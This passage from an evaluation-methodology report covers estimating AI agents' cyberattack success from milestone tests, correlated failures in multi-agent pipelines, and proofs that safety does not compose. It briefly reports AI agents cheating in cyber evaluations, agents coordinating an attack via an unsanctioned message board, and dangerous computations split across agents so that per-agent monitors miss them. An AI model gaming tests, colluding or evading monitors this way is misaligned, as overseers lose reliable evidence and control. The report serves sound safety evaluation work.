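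## Single attack steps and complete cyberattacks

Evaluators can safely run a complete cyberattack against a simulated network, whereas they can't follow a biological plan through to an outbreak. They want to know whether an AI agent, a model that uses software tools and chooses its own next action, could break into an organisation and reach its most protected data. Until recently, agents could carry out some of the many steps in such an attack but not the whole sequence, so evaluators estimated the chance of a complete attack from results on its parts.

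Evaluators work from separate steps mainly because complete successes can be rare. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs 1,000 runs on average to see one success. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a success. Realistic targets also take a long time to build. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing its latest simulated network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Some attacks, such as one on a working power company, are too dangerous to run as a trial. Results for separate steps also show where agents get stuck.

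### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in 2024. Evaluators split a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order, start the agent several times at the beginning of each one, and multiply the success rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give a simplified version of the estimate:

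$$P(T) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$$

Here $T$ is completing the task and $M_i$ is passing milestone $i$.

The method can greatly reduce testing. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Phuong and colleagues used these 40 failures to calculate an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability of complete success. A test of complete runs would need about 10,000 failures in a row to support the same bound.

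The product is exact if each factor is the agent's success rate from the states it reaches by itself. Let $s$ be the state in which the agent leaves its work after milestone $i$, including its notes and its remaining budget. Then

$$P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i) = \sum_s P(M_{i+1} \mid s)\,P(s \mid M_i)$$

Phuong and colleagues instead started each run from a human-written solution to the earlier milestones. This measures the agent's success rate from one supplied state, which can be higher or lower than its average success rate from the states it reaches on its own.

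Suppose an agent passes the first of two milestones in half of its runs. In 80% of these successful runs, it leaves its work in good order and then passes the second milestone 90% of the time. In the other 20%, it has used up most of its budget and passes only 10% of the time. It therefore passes the second milestone in 74% of the runs that reach it, and completes the task in 37% of all runs. An evaluator who tests the second milestone separately, with the earlier work in good order and a full budget, would measure a 90% success rate and estimate that the agent completes the task in 45% of runs.

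An example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues has the opposite result. Suppose half of all runs use an approach that works at both milestones, and the other half use one that works at neither. Fresh runs from supplied states pass each milestone 50% of the time, which gives a product of 25%. But every run that passes the first milestone uses the approach that works at both, so the agent completes the task in 50% of runs.

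### Small errors over 32 steps

In a long chain, small errors in the steps' success rates lead to a large error in their product. The table shows this for 32 equally difficult steps, the number in one of AISI's simulated attacks.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Complete runs needed per run at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 158 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 19% | 2.5 |
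| 98% | 52% | 1.4 |
| 99% | 72% | 1.2 |

The last column compares the precision of the two methods. Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone estimate varies no more than a direct estimate with the same number of runs. With $N$ complete runs, or $N$ runs at each step, the variances are approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{direct}} = \frac{P(1-P)}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{milestone}} \approx \frac{P^2}{N}\sum_i \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

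where $p_i$ is the success rate at step $i$ and $P$ is the product of those rates. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, an evaluator needs 158 complete runs to match the precision of one run at each step. At 98% the advantage has almost gone.

More runs reduce random error but don't remove bias. With ten runs at each step and a true success rate of 95% per step, random error would usually leave the estimate for the complete attack between about 9% and 43%. More runs would narrow that range, and random errors at different steps also partly cancel. But if starting each step from a tidy, supplied state raises every step's success rate from 95% to 98%, the estimate will settle at 52% instead of 19%.

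### A check against observed success rates

Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with observed success rates on ten tasks of two to eight milestones. The tasks involved programming, logic and arithmetic, not cyberattacks, and the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers ran each task 100 times in full and each milestone 100 times. They started each later milestone from one of the agent's own successful runs rather than from a supplied state, which could have biased the results.

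The method worked well when a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every milestone's answer in the right order. The estimates were too low by less than 2 percentage points on average, and the observed rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer mattered, the method clearly underestimated success. All ten estimates were too low, by an average of 14 points, and seven of the observed rates fell outside the intervals, though two of those misses were small enough to be sampling error. On a scavenger hunt through computer folders, the estimate was 39% and the observed rate was 79%.

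The estimates were low because agents could reach the right answer without passing every milestone in order. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks with a natural sequence, so they expect more bias on complicated tasks with many possible solutions. For a dangerous capability, such underestimates make an agent look safer than it is.

Phuong and colleagues' other method, which used expert help, had a larger bias. An expert went through the agent's possible next actions from most to least probable and picked the first useful one. If that was the $i$th action, the method assigned the step a success probability of $1/(i(i+1))$, which is only 1/2 even when the agent's first choice was right. On a task that asked the agent to keep doubling a number, the agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the method estimated 0.4%, or about $(1/2)^8$.

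Both papers tested models that are now very old, but the biases come from the methods, so they could also affect estimates for newer agents.

### Repeated attempts

The milestone product covers only one trial, but an attacker can try more than once. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. Suppose a task has $k$ milestones and the agent makes $B$ attempts, each a try at one milestone with a small success probability $p$. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of completing the task is about $Bp^k$. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is about $(Bp)^k/k!$, which rises much faster with the number of attempts.

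They applied this model to the 40 Gemini failures. If failures erase all progress, as when a network fully expels an intruder after each mistake, the record supports a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completion over 169 attempts is at most 1%. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, as when an intruder keeps a foothold in the network, the same record supports the claim for only 10 attempts.

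Both figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the agent never does better at a milestone in deployment than it did from the prepared states, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the tests do not check it. The second is that there is no other route to the goal. This assumption failed when Højmark and colleagues graded only final answers.

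### Complete runs on a simulated network

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, to test whole attacks. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, Cooling Tower, where no model had completed the attack before.

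Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 was 2 in 10, according to The Decoder, and its May figure was 3 in 10. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview had improved. Both versions had the same name, so a risk assessment that cites "Mythos Preview" has to specify which one.

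### What an average step count shows

An average of 16 steps out of 32 does not mean that a model has an even chance of finishing. If $S$ is the number of steps completed in a run, then

$$\text{average of } S = \sum_{j=1}^{32} P(S \ge j)$$

The chance of finishing is only the last term, $P(S \ge 32)$. Ten runs could average 16 steps because all of them stopped halfway, or because five finished and five completed no steps. An average of 16 therefore means that at most 50% of the runs finished, and possibly none did, as in Opus 4.6's ten runs.

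Mythos Preview's three finished runs account for about four-fifths of the gap between its average and Opus 4.6's. Those three runs contributed 96 of its roughly 220 steps, and the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

An evaluator could estimate the completion rate by assuming that all steps are equally hard and that the first failure ends a run. An average of 16 completed steps would then imply a 95.3% success rate per step and a 22% completion rate, and an average of 22 would imply 97.6% and 46%. The observed completion rates were lower, at 0% and 30%. Some later steps may be harder than average, though ten runs per model are too few to be sure.

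Agents can also retry a failed step until their budget runs out, so a step's success rate depends on the budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

The model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, so an evaluator doesn't need success rates for the 32 individual steps to show that it can complete the attack. But this result does not show that the model could complete an attack on a defended company. AISI says that its simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, that the model faced no penalty for triggering alerts, and that the results assume an attacker already has access to the network.

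Estimating the completion rate on a defended network requires combining results again. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through, so a completion rate of 60% would fall to 12%. With a 2% chance at each step, it would fall to 31%. AISI's runs can't show which figure is more realistic, because nobody was trying to stop the agent.

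### A harder network with no planned route

AISI has since tested a better-protected network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, while an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate above about 74% on this test.

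AISI did not plant a route through Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. The milestone method would have been a poor fit because evaluators can't list the steps of a route they don't know about. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports a modest median cost per run, $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Once such a network exists and a model often completes the attack, evaluators have little reason to estimate its completion rate from results on individual steps.

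The test still left out part of an attack. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. The success rate therefore measures how often models succeeded when they started with this access. The chance of a full attack from outside also depends on how often a model could gain that access. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

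Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team or incident response, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more computing power or better tools could improve them. That is reasonable for this network, but the models could do worse against an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, though he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

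Even with a direct test, evaluators need to check how the agent succeeded. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent reaches the target by exploiting a flaw in the test, its success is weak evidence that it could reach a target on a real network.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Estimates of real-world damage depend on the completion rate and also on who attacks, how often and with what consequences. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that no existing cybersecurity benchmark linked scores to specific threats, such as a model running a ransomware attack by itself. It argues that early risk models must therefore rely heavily on expert judgment, as nuclear regulators have done for power plants.

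*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine attack scenarios. The modellers break each scenario into risk factors and use threat intelligence and past cases to estimate each factor's value when attackers use little or no AI. They then choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark results, and estimate how much AI at that level would change each factor. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they made estimates, saw the group's answers and revised their own. Language models also produced estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. Finally, the modellers combine the estimates across experts and risk factors.

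The critical inference is from a benchmark result to an attacker's success rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks the estimator to imagine a model that can consistently solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder. The estimator then judges how often a particular type of attacker with access to that model would succeed at a particular step against a particular target. The estimator must therefore use expert judgment to infer how well people could use a model against an organisation from how well the model solves a test problem, and the accuracy of that judgment limits the accuracy of the final estimate.

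Two cases give some reason to doubt that accuracy. Specialists and forecasters expected much higher success rates than novices achieved in the laboratory trial. AISI built Zero Energy to be harder than its earlier networks, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Neither case tested these risk models, but they show that informed people can both overestimate and underestimate what AI will make possible.

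Under the methodology, experts give a minimum and a maximum probability as well as a final estimate, so the uncertainty at each step can be carried through the calculation. How much it grows depends on whether errors at different steps are related. Suppose an expert gives each of four steps a probability of 40% and thinks each figure could be too high or too low by a factor of two. The product is 2.6%. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the range for the product is about 0.6% to 10%. If the expert has misjudged the model's ability in the same way at every step, the range is 0.16% to 41%. Shared errors are likely here, since an expert may use the same benchmark result to judge several steps.

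Benchmarks can also become too easy to measure the limits of a model's ability. In AISI's May tests, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in a set of narrower cyber problems on every attempt, even with a small token budget. When a model solves the hardest task in a set, an expert who sees only that result can't tell how much further the model's ability extends.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* suggests building evaluations that closely resemble real conditions for each measurable step, which would reduce the need for judgment. Evaluators would still have to choose each test's starting state. They could check their choices on a simulated network by predicting the attack's completion rate from the step results, then running the whole attack to compare.

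## Component reliability in agent pipelines

Developers increasingly build systems in which several agents pass work to one another. For example, one agent might calculate a customer's refund and another might write the message that confirms it. To estimate such a pipeline's reliability, developers can test each agent separately and multiply the success rates, much as evaluators do with the steps of a cyberattack. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that every reliability argument they know of for multi-agent systems uses this method.

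Multiplying the agents' success rates assumes that they fail independently. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of tasks, and the system needs both to succeed. The system succeeds on 81% of tasks (0.9 × 0.9) if the agents fail independently, but on 90% if they fail on the same tasks.

If one agent's job is to catch the other's errors, the system fails only when both agents fail. When each agent fails on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, the system's failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always fail on the same tasks, the rate is 10%, the same as for one agent without a checker.

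Whether multiplying is too pessimistic or too optimistic therefore depends on the design. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + c, \qquad P(\text{both fail}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2) + c$$

where $c$ is the covariance, which is positive if the agents tend to fail on the same tasks. In the example, it rises from 0 under independence to 0.09 when the failures coincide completely.

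### An experiment with 18,000 missions

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often agents fail together. They gave pairs of agents short retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Each agent had a contract, a list of conditions that its work had to meet, and ordinary code rather than a language model checked the hard conditions. The second agent worked from the first agent's output, and a task succeeded only if both agents met their contracts.

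The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B. The second was another copy of the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from a different vendor. Each combination ran 6,000 missions under a preregistered plan. The last column shows how often both agents failed, as a share of the missions on which at least one did.

| Second agent | Both failed | Only first failed | Only second failed | Neither failed | Overlap |
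|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% |

When both agents ran the same model, one failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Multiplying their success rates gives an expected mission success rate of 38.1%, but the actual rate was 59.7%. Assuming independence therefore made this pipeline look much less reliable than it was, although Bhardwaj and colleagues stress that the assumption makes systems look safer than they are.

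Their warning applies to designs in which agents back each other up. In their example, three copies of a model each fail 39% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their failures were independent, the vote would fail 34% of the time. With the dependence they measured, it would fail about 37% of the time, only about two points less than a single copy. The 37% figure is illustrative, since the data on pairs don't fully determine how often a vote among three fails.

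A handoff can itself cause two agents to fail together, because the second may receive bad input from the first. But in smaller secondary experiments where agents worked on the same mission without seeing one another's output, two copies of Mistral Small still had an overlap of 83% to 85%. Errors passed between agents therefore can't fully explain the joint failures.

### Changing the model or the vendor

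The overlap percentages misleadingly make the same-vendor model look like a better partner than the different-vendor one. Ministral failed on 51% of missions and Mistral Small on 39%, so the overlap could not have exceeded 77% even if Ministral had failed on every mission that Mistral Small did.

The odds ratio avoids this limit. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 780 for two copies of one model, 130 when that model was paired with Ministral, and 110 when it was paired with Gemma. Using a different model cut the ratio by a factor of six to seven, and the ratio also fell clearly in the secondary experiments.

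Changing the vendor as well made no reliable further difference in the main experiment. The odds ratio was 1.2 times as high with Ministral as with Gemma (95% interval 0.9 to 1.7). Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted a difference and report that the prediction failed. But the two secondary experiments both gave a factor of about 1.6, and a rough pooling of all three gives 1.4 (1.1 to 1.8), which looks more like a small effect than none. Each condition used only one model, however, so the effect could come from the models rather than their vendors.

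Bhardwaj and colleagues advise developers who want redundancy to use different models, but the table suggests that this does not always reduce joint failures. Both agents failed on 36.3% of missions with two copies of Mistral Small, 33.1% when the second agent was Gemma and 38.2% when it was Ministral. Ministral, a weaker model, produced slightly more joint failures than a second copy of Mistral Small, even though its failures were less closely associated with the first agent's.

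Some of the association probably arises because some missions are harder than others. Suppose every agent fails 90% of the time on 40% of missions and 5% of the time on the rest. Two agents that fail independently within each group would still have an overlap of 72%. The missions came from six generators, so differences in difficulty could account for much of the overlap between different models. They are less likely to explain the extra association between copies of one model, because all three combinations drew on the same mix of tasks. Calculating the overlap separately for each kind of task would help settle this.

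The study has other limits. It is a preprint, and Bhardwaj and colleagues were testing an assumption in their own framework, for which they also provide software. They disclose that they turned to the odds ratio after seeing the results, although the statistic they had registered also shows less dependence with Gemma than with a second copy of Mistral Small. Ministral is a different model from Mistral Small and also a weaker one, so the comparison can't fully separate the two effects. The main experiment used three mid-sized models that failed often, and the 90% figure may not hold for stronger ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues do cite separate work by McDonnell and others, who found 3.5 times as many joint errors among three conventional machine-learning models as would be expected if the errors were independent.

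### Bounds that assume no independence

A developer who doesn't know how failures overlap can still calculate the best and worst cases. For $m$ agents with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_m$,

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i - (m-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

If four agents each succeed on 75% of missions, and a mission succeeds only when all four do, the system's success rate can be anywhere from 0 to 75%. It is 0 if each agent fails on a different quarter of the missions, because every mission then has one failure. It is 75% if all four fail on the same quarter, and about 32% if their failures are independent.

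The range of possible success rates for a pipeline is much narrower when its agents are reliable. If four agents each succeed 99% of the time and all must succeed, the pipeline succeeds between 96% and 99% of the time, so multiplying the four rates can't be far wrong. The narrow range doesn't help when agents are supposed to catch each other's errors. For two agents at 99%, assuming independence gives a 0.01% chance that both fail, but the true chance could be 1%, a hundred times higher.

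Calculating even these bounds requires each agent's success rate within the pipeline, which can differ from its rate in a separate test, as with the steps of a cyberattack. Mistral Small failed on 37.2% of missions when it followed another copy of itself, and on 5.9% in a smaller experiment where it followed Grok 4.5, a stronger model. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the improvement to cleaner input.

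Running agents together narrows the possible range of their joint success rate. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each succeed on 60% of missions, and every pair succeeds together on 46.5%. From the individual rates alone, all three could succeed together on anywhere from 0 to 60% of missions. With the pair rates, the range is 33% to 46.5%. The upper limit is the rate for each pair. The lower limit holds because B and C each succeed on 46.5 of the 60 percentage points where A succeeds, so they must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 points. Multiplying the individual rates, as if the agents were independent, gives 21.6%, which is below this range.

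Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for larger groups with linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value that satisfies a set of constraints. They also allow for sampling error to get a certified floor, a lower limit on the success rate that holds with 95% confidence. For four copies of one model on 717 missions, the floor was 0.2455 based on results for single agents and pairs, and 0.4116 when results for groups of three were added.

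The developer would not need the calculation in this case, because all four agents ran on the same missions. All four succeeded on 53.3% of those missions, and a simpler 95% floor based on that result is about 50%. By the removal test, this direct result replaces the certificate. The calculation is more useful when agents have run in pairs or threes but never all together. Either floor applies only to the kinds of mission, model versions and arrangement of agents that the developer tested.

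A developer could instead fit a statistical model of how failures are related, but the model can be wrong in a way that doesn't show in the data. For the three agents above, a common model (the one-factor Gaussian copula) estimates that all three succeed 39% of the time, although the true rate could be 33%. When Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this case, the model's 95% lower limit was below the true rate in only 36% of trials with 250 missions and 1% of trials with 2,000, instead of the intended 95%. More data narrowed the interval around the wrong number, as it did when evaluators reused a grader's error rates on a new system.

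### Proofs that safety does not compose

Reliability calculations concern how often a system fails. Two formal papers from 2026 instead concern whether it can fail, and both prove that a system may be able to do something forbidden even if every component is safe by itself. Reynolds's non-composition principle is about evidence, whereas these proofs apply even when nobody doubts that each component is safe.

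*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest example. Two agents each have one capability, and a forbidden outcome requires both. For instance, one agent can read patients' records but can't send anything outside the hospital, and another can email anyone but can't read records. Together they can leak a record, though neither can do so alone.

The example works because the outcome needs two capabilities at once. If one capability were always enough to obtain the next, any route to the forbidden outcome would start from a single capability, and an agent with that capability could reach the outcome alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of the 900 recorded multi-tool tasks he examined, 42.6% included a step with more than one prerequisite, but this figure doesn't measure how often such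 steps are dangerous.

Spera's framework assumes a complete list of capabilities and of the rules for combining them. It also assumes that the agents can pool their capabilities and never lose them. The proof covers what the agents could reach, not how likely they are to reach it. Given a complete list, a program can check the whole system quickly. It starts with all the agents' capabilities, adds whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears, and then looks for forbidden outcomes. The proof therefore rules out relying on separate checks of the agents, but still allows a check of the combined system. Writing a complete list is likely to be the hard part in practice.

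Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a similar result for agents that exchange messages. A sender only sends a particular number. A receiver runs a dangerous program if that number arrives, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, because the sender runs no programs and the receiver never gets the number, but when the two are connected, the receiver runs the dangerous program.

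"Alone" here means that no messages arrive, so a tester who tried every possible message would catch the receiver. But Franco and Gershenson show that even this stricter test can miss a danger, because two agents can each run a harmless part of a dangerous computation. A monitor that sees only one agent's part has no reason to block it.

The paper compares the receiver to agents in a recent hacking incident. In that incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, which they also used to coordinate an attack. The comparison is plausible, but the incident doesn't show how each agent would have behaved without the messages.

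These proofs leave several options open. If a monitor can read every agent's context (its inputs and the results of its actions), the problem reduces to monitoring one agent, which is still hard. Different organisations may also not share their agents' contexts. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can in principle check the whole system, but in the worst case the work grows too fast to be practical. A worst-case result doesn't show that any particular system is hard to check, and Franco and Gershenson don't claim that safe agents are impossible to build.

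They also prove that no list of approved agents can identify exactly the safe pairs. A sender of the number 1 is safe with a receiver that reacts only to 2, and a sender of 2 is safe with a receiver that reacts only to 1. All four agents would have to be on the list, but then the list would also approve the unsafe pair of the sender of 1 and the receiver that reacts to 1. A stricter list can still guarantee safety, but it will reject some safe pairs.

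### Contracts between components

Contracts are strict in this way. In the hospital example, the record-reading agent's contract could forbid it to pass on anything that identifies a patient, and the email agent's contract could require it to reject messages that contain such details. If either agent keeps its contract, the pair can't leak a record by this route. These contracts would prevent the leak by changing the components, although Spera writes that better component design cannot fix non-compositional failures. Each component's designer only needs to know what the other component can do.

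Bhardwaj and colleagues set out conditions under which contracts combine. The first agent's output must have the right format and meet the second agent's stated requirements, and it must still meet them after the first agent recovers from an error. The first agent also can't have permission to do anything the second agent's rules prohibit. This is much like aligning the two sides of a join, except that designers do it before the system runs.

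Agents based on language models keep their contracts only some of the time. To multiply those probabilities, Bhardwaj and colleagues must also assume that, given a valid handoff, the second agent's performance doesn't depend on the first's. Adding the failure rates doesn't require that assumption. If each of two agents breaks its contract on at most 1% of missions in the pipeline, both keep their contracts on at least 98%, however their failures are related. But a contract covers only the harms that somebody thought to include, and in Spera's example neither agent breaks any rule set for it alone.

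### Finding the faulty component

The most direct evidence for a claim about the whole system is a test of the whole system. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that governance should cover the system of interacting agents because failures "do not decompose across individual agents".

An end-to-end test is much less useful for deciding what to repair. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that an end-to-end test of a coding system detects a failure but may not reveal which component caused it. Developers may then have to change one component at a time and run everything again, and a single task can take hours. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues work for Tessl, a software company, and their paper presents an argument, not an experiment.

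Components other than the model can affect an agent's score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the same model scored between 58.0% and 79.8% with nine harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs its actions. A developer who saw only the 58% score could easily blame the model. Testing the harness's parts separately could show, for example, that a tool was returning errors.

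Component tests can't find every fault. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures have no single source, because the behaviour appears only when agents interact. In the hospital example, both agents could pass their tests even though the connection between them is faulty.

Developers can get both kinds of information by scoring every component during runs of the whole system. In the experiment with two copies of Mistral Small, comparing the agents' results mission by mission shows that the second agent failed alone on only 52 of 6,000 missions. Even a perfect second agent would therefore have raised the overall success rate by less than one percentage point if the first agent's results stayed the same. A perfect first agent would have raised it by at least three points, and probably more, because the second agent would have received better input. The overall success rate of 59.7% doesn't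 show which agent to improve, and on their own, the separate success rates of 60.6% and 62.9% suggest that both need similar work.

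## What averages and pass marks hide from the next stage

In the experiment with two copies of Mistral Small, the mission-by-mission records showed which agent to repair, but the success rates alone could not. Many evaluation reports give only success rates. A summary figure can be enough for one study but leave out a distinction that the next study needs, so the chain of support can break even if the system and setting stay the same.

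Suppose the maker of the hospital's product tests it on 100 questions, first with the questions alone and then with irrelevant pages from patients' records added. The maker reports that average accuracy stayed the same. The hospital wants to know whether long records will make the product overlook drug interactions, but it can't tell from the average.

### Net change, item instability and the worst tail

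Let $s_{i0}$ be the product's chance of answering question $i$ correctly without the added pages and $s_{i1}$ its chance with them, and let $\delta_i = s_{i1} - s_{i0}$. Reynolds compares three summaries of these changes, the last two of which come from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026):

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i, \qquad \mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|, \qquad \mathrm{WTD}_q = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\delta_{(j)}$$

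Net change, $L$, is the average change, so gains and losses cancel. Item instability, INS, is the average size of the changes, regardless of direction. Worst-tail degradation, WTD, is the average loss among the fraction $q$ of items with the worst changes. Here $\delta_{(j)}$ is the $j$th smallest change and $m$ is $qN$, rounded up.

A report that gives both $L$ and INS lets the reader separate gains from losses. The total gain, averaged over all items, is (INS + $L$)/2, and the total loss is (INS − $L$)/2.

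The first three rows of the table are sets of 100 items that Reynolds constructed, and the fourth is an addition. All four have a net change of zero.

| What happens to the 100 items | Net change | Item instability | Worst-tail degradation (worst 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 improve by 0.20 and 50 worsen by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nothing moves, but ten items fail badly throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
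| 90 improve by 0.11 and 10 worsen by 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Item instability shows the movement in the second set but doesn't separate that set from the fourth, where the product goes from always right to always wrong on ten questions. If those ten questions concern drug interactions and the hospital's patients take many drugs, the product could fail on most of its work there. The net change gives every question equal weight, so it predicts the change at the hospital only if the hospital's cases have the same mix as the questions.

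The ten bad items in the third set have an expected loss of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, with or without the added pages. A product that always overlooks the same interaction is stable, so no measure of change will detect the fault. In a simulation of this kind, Reynolds estimated a worst-tail change of 0.0013 and a worst-tail loss of 0.79. The simulation shows that an evaluator with item-level data can distinguish change from loss, but not how often real evaluations contain such items.

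A report on losses also has to specify whether "worst" means the worst outcomes or the highest risk. Suppose each of 100 letters has the same 10% chance of a serious error. Nearly all of the ten letters with the worst outcomes will contain errors, even though they were no riskier than the rest. A hospital deciding which letters need a second reader should rank them by risk, because a ranking by outcome partly reflects bad luck.

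### Irrelevant text added to benchmark questions

Gains and losses also cancel in real data, as they do in the second set. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Every model answered each question 20 times on its own and 20 times after a block of about 10,000 tokens of invented words made from random letters. There were ten blocks, and each was used twice per question. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers.

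The table gives results for five of the models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The last three columns are in percentage points, and the last two are corrected for sampling noise.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Net change | Item instability | Worst-tail degradation (worst tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
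| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Scores on the worst tenth of questions fell about twice as far for GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.20 as for GPT-5.5, though the three models look equally robust if you see only the net changes.

Over all 32 combinations of model and benchmark, Reynolds gives a median absolute net change of 0.0068 and a median item instability of 0.0678, ten times as large. The instability figure appears not to be corrected for noise. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its accuracy in two sets of 20 answers will differ by 12.5 points on average, even if the added text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise by resampling the answers given without added text, and subtract it. Their corrected figures have a median of about 0.040, still roughly six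 times the net change. The true median probably lies between 0.040 and 0.068, because subtracting all the noise tends to overcorrect for questions that really did change.

The worst tail also needs a correction because an evaluator who picks the questions whose scores fell furthest will partly pick those with unlucky samples. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the uncorrected fall is 36.8 points. The fall was 29.0 points (95% interval 19.9 to 38.1) when Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to select the worst questions and the other half to measure it.

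Even item instability hides some changes in this study, because each $\delta_i$ averages over ten blocks of text. If one block helps a model with a question and another hurts it equally, the question appears stable.

The 32 comparisons are not independent, because each benchmark's questions appear in eight of them and each model appears in four. Several of the models come from one company, and all the comparisons share a grader. Reynolds calls them "one crossed dataset". A claim about benchmarks in general would rest on four benchmarks.

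### Whether another model's results can fill the gap

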